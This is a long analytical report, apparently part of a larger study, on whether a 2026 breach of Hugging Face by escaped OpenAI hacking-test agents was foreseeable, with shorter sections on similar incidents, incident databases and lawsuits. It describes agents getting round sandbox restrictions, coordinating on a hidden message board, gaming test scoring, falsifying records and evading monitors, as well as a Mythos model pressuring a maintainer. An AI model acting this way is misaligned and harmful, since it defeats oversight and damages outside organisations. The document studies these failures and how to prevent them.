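In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cline had failed to act on a warning from an outsider, whereas OpenAI's warnings came from its own staff and security tools, the first more than six weeks before the breach. Whether the breach was foreseeable and preventable therefore depends mainly on who knew of these warnings and what they did.

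Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, released an outside investigation the same day. It covered how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI responded.

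### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but all of them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Since May, agents in various training runs and tests had misused this service to get online and to leave notes for one another on what OpenAI calls a message board.

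| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
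| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity around the package service | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
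| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI linked the breach to its agents a week after it ended, partly by luck. The 19 July alert concerned a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI without that alert, because its investigators had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

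OpenAI's report ends with a list of key events, 18 of them from before 5 July. All 18 are things that agents did, which isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about them at the time. On 26 May, for example, agents created a repository on Hugging Face's site using Hugging Face credentials they had found on the public internet. This can't count as an ignored warning, although it looks like practice for the July breach, because the report does not say that anyone noticed it at the time and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected. The list also omits two warnings that staff did see, in late May and on 27 June, which appear only in the body of the report.

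### Three warnings

The late May warning meets the first half of the internal-signal test, since OpenAI admits that a team saw agents getting online when they were not allowed to. It is less certain that the response was inadequate, because OpenAI has not said which team it was, what the team wrote down or whom it told. Some of OpenAI's training runs had permission to use the internet, so the team might have thought the access came from a wrong setting. But inadequacy counts as supported, because agents could still get online through the package service six weeks later and the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board.

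On 27 June, the people on call investigated an alert and confirmed that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts had led to nothing, but the responders had already confirmed this one when they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The responders' best excuse is that a tool for detecting hackers is bound to go off during a hacking test. Such agents normally scan networks, and the responders may have thought all the activity was inside the test. That explains the scanning better than it explains the message board, which was not part of the test. The agents had also gained administrator-level control of the package service the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July. The responders could have found this a week earlier if they had looked further, or stopped the run while they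 looked.

OpenAI took the 5 July warning much more seriously. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They soon set up a new message board.

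OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. By then one group of employees had known about the board for about eight days and another for about six weeks. OpenAI has not said whether the leaders knew about the internet access in May.

Whether the decision to restart was reasonable depends partly on what those leaders knew. If they knew only that agents had used a flaw, and that responders had closed it and rebuilt the service, resuming the tests two days later was defensible. A manager who also knew about May and June would have known that agents had got online before and were telling one another how to get around restrictions, so closing one flaw would have been much less reassuring. The individual decisions may therefore have been more reasonable than the company's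 conduct as a whole. It is still fair to judge OpenAI by what its employees collectively knew, because passing on a warning takes very little effort.

The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August differ by one word on this point. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says "should have". With "should", OpenAI comes close to admitting fault; with "could", it concedes only that a different outcome was possible. Both statements begin "with the benefit of hindsight", which fits some of the evidence but not the 5 July compromise, which staff recognised as serious on the day. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either statement, because an earlier response might have failed, as the response of 5 July did.

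### What insiders told the press

Before the August report, outsiders had to rely on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises several press investigations from July. Reuters reported that staff had found notes in which an agent explained how to get around internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked.

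OpenAI's report later confirmed that staff had seen agents break out before July, but it did not confirm every detail. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, Reuters could not establish that the notes or the disabled monitors were connected to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The most serious allegation is that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The Financial Times attributed this to some of its sources, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* quotes its report. OpenAI has since found, in what it describes as reviews carried out after the breach, that its training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment. It also found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. These findings show that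 the warning would have been correct, but not that anyone gave it, so the claim remains an allegation.

### Had OpenAI predicted it?

The Stack reported that two weeks before the escape, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had publicly described how the company was guarding against "almost exactly that scenario". In a talk on 1 July about sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents run, he said that models might become overzealous in trying to help and attempt to take full control of the machine they were running on.

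The talk is good evidence that people at OpenAI expected agents to attack their sandboxes, but weaker evidence that they had predicted this incident. Bhardwaj's remedy was a stronger wall between the sandbox and the machine beneath it. That would not have closed the route the agents used to get online, which was a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. Under the shared-mitigation rule, the breach is therefore a different failure from the one described in the talk. In the remarks that The Stack quotes, Bhardwaj also did not predict that agents would cooperate or attack another company. OpenAI's observations in May are much better evidence than the talk because they involved the same service and the same result.

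OpenAI's report supports arguments both for and against the breach having been foreseeable. In it, OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task as intended, "a long-standing problem" that it has studied for a decade. But it also describes the breach as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents astray, and says the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws.

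Early research on reward hacking gave reason to expect that agents would cheat, but it did not show how to build a test environment that would contain them. In OpenAI's example from ten years ago, a program played a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. A better scoring rule would fix that, but would not keep a persistent agent off the internet.

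The claim that the combination was rare is harder to accept. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype, to be persistent and to work with other agents. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the breach. Staff had seen the message board in May. The unknown software flaws were a surprise, but a test environment for skilled hackers has to allow for flaws that its builders have not found.

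OpenAI was running so many agents that an escape could be likely even if very few of them would misbehave. The outside investigators put the number launched in the tens of thousands. Suppose it was only 10,000, spread evenly across the tasks. About 2,200 of them would have had a task that no model had ever solved. If each of those had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability of at least one escape would be about 89%. One escape was nearly enough, because the agents told each other what they had learned.

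Independent tests had also shown what the models could do. According to The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI concluded that the exact course of events was hard to foresee but that several benchmarks had already revealed the necessary skills. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by the writer of Epoch's analysis, says that the hack needed no abilities beyond those already known from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows that both models' hacking skills were far above the earlier trend, so precautions designed a year before could have quickly become outdated. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because the test was meant to find out how well a new model could hack, and OpenAI could not safely assume the answer when it decided how to contain the model.

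Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, later listed five things she had been wrong about when she began. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but about 1,200 had found each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. She had thought they were trying to steal the answers, but most wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. She also had not expected the agents to communicate so much, to be so willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try so hard to falsify the records of what they had done.

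Cotra has thought about AI risk for years, so her surprise is good evidence that few outsiders would have foreseen those details. But she started from OpenAI's first public statement and press reports, and lacked the observations OpenAI's staff had made in May and June. The details that surprised her also matter little for the main precautions, because a test environment with no route to the internet holds back agents regardless of their number or goals. The scale of the cooperation matters more for judging the responders, who could not have been expected on 27 June to imagine 700 agents attacking another company.

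### Whether monitoring could have stayed on

OpenAI ran these tests without several safeguards that protect its public products. It argues that those safeguards would have made a large difference.

One safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on records from the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is the right kind of evidence for the detection test, because auto-review existed before July and the records are real. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many records it used, how it chose them or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

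OpenAI also says that its production settings, which are standing instructions and the software that connects a model to its tools, can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The company measured this using an evaluation it built after the breach, when it knew exactly which behaviour to look for. It claims only that the settings "can" achieve this reduction, and its report is inconsistent about which settings it tested. One part credits ChatGPT's settings, and another credits those of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

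Even taken at face value, a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach. If it had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, those seven could still have done serious damage, because a single agent found the way into Hugging Face's servers and hundreds of others then copied it. But so few agents might never have found each other. A full rerun with thousands of agents sharing a network could settle this, but OpenAI has not reported one.

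OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of the safeguards. It wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, and a filter that blocks hacking would have blocked the test. The company says its filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, presumably including the honest attempts. Instructions to be cautious could also lower the scores and make a dangerous model look safe.

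Monitoring is different because it need not restrain the agent. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of misconduct. Before the breach, it ran them on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. Running them on the tests would not have changed any agent's score. OpenAI could also have set auto-review to raise alarms without blocking anything.

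The cost of monitoring the agents was probably reasonable, though OpenAI has not published it. The outside investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse the records of some 1,300 agents, or about $300 each. At that rate, monitoring 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. A monitor should cost far less per agent, because it reads each record once and looks only for danger, while the investigators went over theirs repeatedly to answer many questions. The best evidence that the cost was reasonable is that OpenAI already paid for such monitoring elsewhere. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every training run and test in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

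It is less clear that the monitors would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company has expanded that system since July and used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. It has not reported how the July version would have performed. That version might have done well, because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

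An alert also has to lead to action. Staff had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, confirmed that both were real, and let the tests continue or resume. They might have responded the same way to a third alert on 10 July, so even the improved monitors might not have been enough on their own. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it has changed its rules as well as its software. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. With that rule in force, the older monitors might have been enough.

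Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The evidence supports this, since agents spent three days inside another company's systems without anyone at OpenAI noticing. That does not mean better monitoring alone would have prevented the breach.

### The case for a sealed test environment

Outside security experts mostly criticised the test environment. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that OpenAI should have run such a test on computers completely cut off from the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a live connection to a package service, because a person or a separate program could have fetched the software and put it where the agents could only read it. He added that high-security tests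 commonly use a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

Both men were speaking after the breach, so hindsight probably had some influence on them, but neither proposal depends on knowing what these agents would do. Read-only copies and isolated computers are old practices, and two engineers working from Keirstead's description would build much the same thing. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that the agents' tactics "are not new" either. Keirstead also said nobody seemed to have been monitoring the environment, which the August report partly contradicts, because a security tool had raised the alarm in June.

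OpenAI responds that some research needs packages or web pages, and that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". This is a reasonable defence of the environment as a whole, which served many kinds of work, but it is weaker for ExploitGym. The software needed for a fixed set of 898 tasks should be easier to install in advance than the software needed for open-ended research. Most of the agents involved also came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no product launch depended on testing it that week.

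On 20 July OpenAI first cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment, and it later removed the package service from it completely. Neither step required inventing anything, so both were available on 7 July. However, cutting off the whole environment interrupted a great deal of other work, and the replacement architecture that OpenAI is building is a much larger project. A fair assessment would therefore compare what OpenAI did on 7 July with the narrower option of cutting off only the hacking tests.

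OpenAI could also have left out the tasks that no model had solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so omitting them would probably have removed most of the temptation. The objection is that it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and the very hard ones are the most informative about a new model. OpenAI has instead chosen to train its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which should preserve the test's value if the training works.

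| Precaution | Documentation | Affordability | Causation | Verdict on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route from hacking tests to the internet, even through shared services | Shown | Supported | Supported | Skipped practice supported |
| No restart after 5 July until staff had reviewed the May and June reports | Shown | Supported | Supported, less firmly | Skipped practice supported, less firmly |
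| Monitoring the agents' reasoning during tests | Shown | Supported | Unknown | Unproven |
| Filters that block hacking | Shown | Contradicted | Supported | No adequate fix |

The second precaution is less certain to have worked than the first because a review would have helped only if it had led someone to close the remaining routes. Staff would have been looking for a flaw that nobody had yet discovered, but they would not have needed to find it if they had decided after the review to disconnect the package service.

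### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They had seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

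OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment but accepted computing credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text.

Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues learned a lot. They read the agents' private reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained otherwise, and corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They also provided evidence on whether clearer instructions would have prevented the attack. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published its instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent could use only the specified flaw, and many agents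 recognised that the attack was outside their task. Clearer wording would therefore probably not have stopped them.

The investigation cannot settle most of the case against OpenAI, as the terms show:

- **Internal signals:** The late May warning fell outside the agreed dates. The events of 27 June and 5 July fell inside them, but none of the seven questions concerned how staff had responded.
- **Detection:** The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, so nobody independent has checked the figures for auto-review, the production settings or the improved monitors.
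- **Affordability:** No question dealt with what a safer test would have cost.
- **Documentation:** The investigators did not examine whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, which would have shown how much OpenAI had seen before.

They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it came out. The timeline therefore depends almost entirely on the company's account. OpenAI's admissions, such as the decision to let the June run continue, are credible because they damage the company. Its statement that leaders did not know about the message board is harder to classify, because it excuses the leaders but also shows that the company failed to pass on two warnings.

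Critics argued that OpenAI should not call the investigation independent. Some objected to the small team, short period and narrow questions, and asked why nobody had examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Others pointed to the right to redact and the investigators' dependence on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets in cases such as the Uber crash. Critics also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, because that model had taken part in the attack.

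The investigators concede much of this. They warn that they could not rule out deception by the model they used, and that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming, twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. METR had published a wider list of questions for such investigations a month earlier, so it knew which questions it was leaving out.

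The investigators' defence is convincing about what the report contains. Much of the report is embarrassing to OpenAI, and a company that had used its redaction right aggressively would hardly have left in the number of agents involved or their attempts to falsify records. But the critics are right about the omissions. The investigation did not examine OpenAI's response in June, so it cannot be cited as evidence that the company responded well or badly then.

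Governments may obtain better evidence on that question. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages from late May and 27 June could show who learned of the warnings and why nobody stopped the tests.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

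Other organisations also lost control of tests. Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm had resulted.

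Whether these incidents suggest that the whole industry was careless or that the failure was hard to foresee depends on what each organisation could have known when it ran its test. OpenAI's observations from May and June were not public until August, so other organisations cannot be faulted for not acting on them in July. The public learned of the Hugging Face breach on 16 July and of OpenAI's role on 21 July. An organisation that ran its test before then had to rely on older evidence and its own experience.

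Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) mentions an earlier report, from March 2026, in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that had diverted computing chips during its training. The incident is a reason to monitor agents in training, but a weaker precedent for keeping a hacking test off the internet.

On 21 July, AISI announced that every model it had tested had tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task or explicitly forbidden. The announcement came too late to warn OpenAI, whose agents had already finished their attack. But AISI must have had at least some of the results before it published them, which gave it good reason to expect that a model with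 internet access might go beyond its task.

AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in its test, and the safeguards against hacking were off. A sealed environment would have prevented the incident but would also have changed what the test measured. Telling the model that its targets were real people would have been easier but would probably have failed, since the model attacked just as often when AISI replayed the scenario with such a warning. Requiring a person to approve anything the model sent to a stranger looks more promising. This would have slowed the test, though there is no public information on how much.

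Anthropic's and Meta's tests are harder to judge, because Axios gives neither their dates nor the precautions in place. If the tests took place before 21 July, neither company can be blamed for not learning from OpenAI's announcement, though each may have had internal warnings like OpenAI's. Organisations that have run hacking tests since 26 August have had access to a public description of the failure and of several ways to prevent it.

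## How often public information can meet the tests

The incidents examined so far left unusually good evidence, such as a federal investigation, a trial record or a company's own admissions. Most AI incidents leave only a few news articles, so whether outsiders can usually tell a skipped practice from bad luck depends on what those articles contain and whether anyone can make companies disclose the rest.

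### What an incident database contains

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest public collections of AI failures. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying much safer. But aviation databases contain the findings of professional investigators, while the AI database relies on news reports.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how entries are created. Anyone can submit an article through a web form. Editors review it and group articles about the same event into one incident. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, as long as the submitter can plausibly argue that harm occurred.

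In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. A handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each. One said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time. Nearly all the articles are in English, and journalists prefer stories that are surprising or controversial.

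A year later the total had reached 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). These later figures come from a separate tracker at MIT, which may count differently. If the counts are comparable, the year added 404 incidents and 756 reports, or fewer than two reports per incident, compared with almost five before.

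Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly ran it and the people harmed. None of these fields covers what the organisation knew beforehand, which checks it ran or what a precaution would have cost. Labels for the type of harm and the technical cause are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors add them inconsistently.

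The database's labels for causes are also too broad to identify a precaution. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities. The database attributes the insults to "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might learn that the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, and could then identify better instructions as a specific precaution.

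### What researchers have learned from the database

The editors knew that news articles lacked technical detail, and in 2023 they began tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response.

Even that figure is too high. When the researchers read the tagged reports, 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Some were reactions from victims, parents or legislators. Others were remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, which often blamed somebody else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

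Only five reports were official statements that a developer or user had volunteered, so they cover at most five of the 962 incidents. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's second account of the update that made its chatbot flatter users was far more informative than these statements, so it is a poor guide to what companies usually publish.

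Companies seem to explain themselves less often when they both built and ran the system, even though they have nobody else to blame. Such cases make up almost 45% of all incidents in the database, but only 33% of those with a tagged response.

Richards and colleagues warn that their sample is biased, so they cannot determine how often companies respond to AI harms in general. A company may have responded even when an incident has no tag, because an editor had to find the company's statement before adding one. The study also did not try to establish which incidents were preventable.

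In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models trained by others, surveyed another 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the same database. The developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were choosing a model. They also complained of a lack of concrete guidance.

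This is useful evidence of what a competent developer should know, though people who agree to an hour's interview about AI failures may be more aware of them than most. The interviewees were not responsible for the 874 incidents, so the study cannot show what any responsible party knew or whether it had an affordable precaution available. Sorting incidents by type shows which failures are reported most often in the news, but even a common failure may have no good fix.

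### An estimate for each test

No published study appears to have scored a sample of AI incidents on the four tests and the causation requirement, so the shares below are based on judgement about typical entries in the database rather than measurement. They estimate how often an outsider could reach at least "supported" or "contradicted" from public evidence.

| What has to be settled | Share of incidents | Main obstacle |
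|---|---|---|
| Documentation | About two-thirds | Articles often omit how the failure happened |
| Affordability | About a quarter | Lost function and engineering time are private |
| Causation | About one in seven | The company holds the logs |
| Detection | About one in ten | Outsiders cannot test the version that failed |
| Internal signals | Fewer than one in twenty | Warnings stay inside the organisation |

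The documentation test is the easiest to meet because research papers, regulators' notices and earlier news stories are public and dated. Many failures also recur. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and 44 involving scams, almost all of which used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices). However, in 9.4% of incidents neither the developer nor the user of the system is known, so outsiders cannot assess what they knew.

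The larger difficulty is deciding whether an earlier failure was of the same kind. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two self-driving car crashes involving the same vehicle and similar injuries. In one the car braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misread a stop sign, so the crashes probably call for different precautions. An outsider who reads only that a self-driving car has injured someone cannot tell which earlier crashes are relevant.

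An outsider can often judge whether a precaution was practical if the precaution is publicly visible. If one companion app checks its users' ages and another does not, the first is evidence that the second could have done so too. Outsiders can seldom make this judgment about a hidden filter, because only the company knows how many harmless conversations it would block.

Determining causation usually requires a record of the system's inputs and actions. The main exception is when a precaution, such as giving an agent read-only access to a database, would have made the harm impossible.

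To meet the detection test, an outsider needs the same version of the system, but companies regularly update or retire their models. Outsiders have the best chance when the product's code is public, as it was when Khan tested an attack on a copy of Cline's project.

Internal warnings normally become public through a leak, a lawsuit, an official investigation or an admission, all of which are rare.

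Calling something a skipped practice requires meeting all three tests of documentation, affordability and causation. If the tests were independent, an outsider could settle all three in about 2% of incidents (⅔ × ¼ × ⅐). The actual share should be higher, because a good investigation tends to produce evidence on several at once, but it cannot exceed 14%, the share for causation alone. A reasonable guess is about 7%. An outsider can reject the accusation more often, because evidence against any one of the three is enough.

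These shares depend heavily on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Charlotin's list of invented court citations had 2,184 cases by October 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had in March, and a court file is usually enough to settle all three parts. If every such case counted separately, outsiders could judge well over half of all incidents, but a chatbot death or runaway agent would be no easier to judge.

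### The evidence an investigator would need

Public information about an AI failure usually doesn't reveal its cause. For example, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant meant that one email could make it leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders know what the attack did, but not whether Copilot mistook the planted instructions for its user's request or identified them as outside text and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might help with the first error but would do little about the second. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

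Combining Ezell and colleagues' list of evidence with the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping covers most of the tests:

| Evidence | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Logs of prompts, reasoning, actions and filter results | Causation, detection |
| Access to the exact version that failed | Detection, causation |
| Test results and records of changes to the system | Documentation, detection |
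| Risk registers, approvals and records of who escalated what | Documentation, internal signals |

Neither list includes the cost of precautions that the company considered and rejected, so an investigator with everything on both lists might still be unable to judge whether the company could have afforded them. The investigator would also need engineers' estimates, the false alarm rate and the results of any user trials.

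Standard incident forms would not supply the missing information. Sidhu and colleagues compare templates from the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their common elements are the timeline, the system, the cause and the impact. A company could complete all four thoroughly without disclosing that it had known about the problem for a year.

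Some of the evidence disappears quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. A user harmed in March who finds a lawyer in June may discover that the record no longer exists. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does something risky, such as helping with financial decisions.

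Storing chatbot conversations for longer creates a privacy risk for the people it is meant to protect. These conversations can be extremely private, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

Investigators also cannot assume that every log is reliable. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. AI agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR argued in a post of 6 October 2026, listed in its *Updates*, that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, because AIs are starting to cover up misbehaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already tried to falsify records of their actions.

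### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a standard for investigating such incidents. Companies would log every case in which an agent seriously defied its users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the worst cases.

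METR had plenty of material to justify this. Its May report on the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The agents had escaped from test environments, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* describes an investigation that would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it deceived anyone. Investigators would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address that cause.

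To do this, investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

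This access would greatly improve the evidence on detection and causation, since investigators could switch a safeguard on and see whether it stopped the agent. Searching the training data could also reveal that the same thing had happened dozens of times before, which would help show what the company should have known. But METR mainly wants to explain why an agent misbehaved. An investigator could answer all of METR's questions without asking what a safer test would have cost or which manager had read the warnings. Investigators could ask about both in staff interviews.

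The proposal also depends on companies agreeing to it. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI gave them far less access than METR had proposed in July. Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR.

A body with those powers could investigate a company that had refused to cooperate, which METR cannot do. But it would probably take on few cases, since the NTSB spent twenty months on the Uber crash. Voluntary access has already produced results in narrower areas. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The detection test requires this kind of evidence, from independent tests done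 before an incident.

### How much a complaint proves

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, as the Tesla trial showed. But most of what the public reads about lawsuits comes from the complaint, the initial filing that sets out the plaintiff's accusations. Complaints mix kinds of statements that deserve very different amounts of trust.

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, and the company's two founders. Many specific allegations in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* were blacked out until October, when the state filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports on the newly visible passages.

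| Kind of statement | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted record | A March 2025 email told the help centre that a chatbot had urged a user to jump off a bridge | Supported |
| The state's reading | The company had no safety measures at all | Alleged |
| The company's reply | It prioritises its users' safety | Alleged |
| Finding by a court | None | |

The quotations count as "supported" because a state's lawyers are unlikely to invent an email that the company could look up. They do not count as "shown", because the state picked the excerpts and no court has tested them. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear. In one, a chatbot told a user who felt bad about their appearance to starve themselves. Readers cannot tell how long that conversation was, what the user had asked for or whether the user was a child, although the state alleges that some users were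 children.

The email is the most useful item for the internal-signal test because it is dated and went to an address the company was supposed to monitor. It does not show who read it or what they did. To judge the company's response, an outsider would also need to know how many similar emails the help centre received.

It is easier to establish that the danger was documented. The chats date from 2025. In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him, so the company had very public notice of the danger. The accusation that the company had no safety measures is too broad to test. A critic would need to name a missing measure, such as a filter that stops a character from encouraging self-harm, and show that it would have caught these messages without ruining ordinary fiction.

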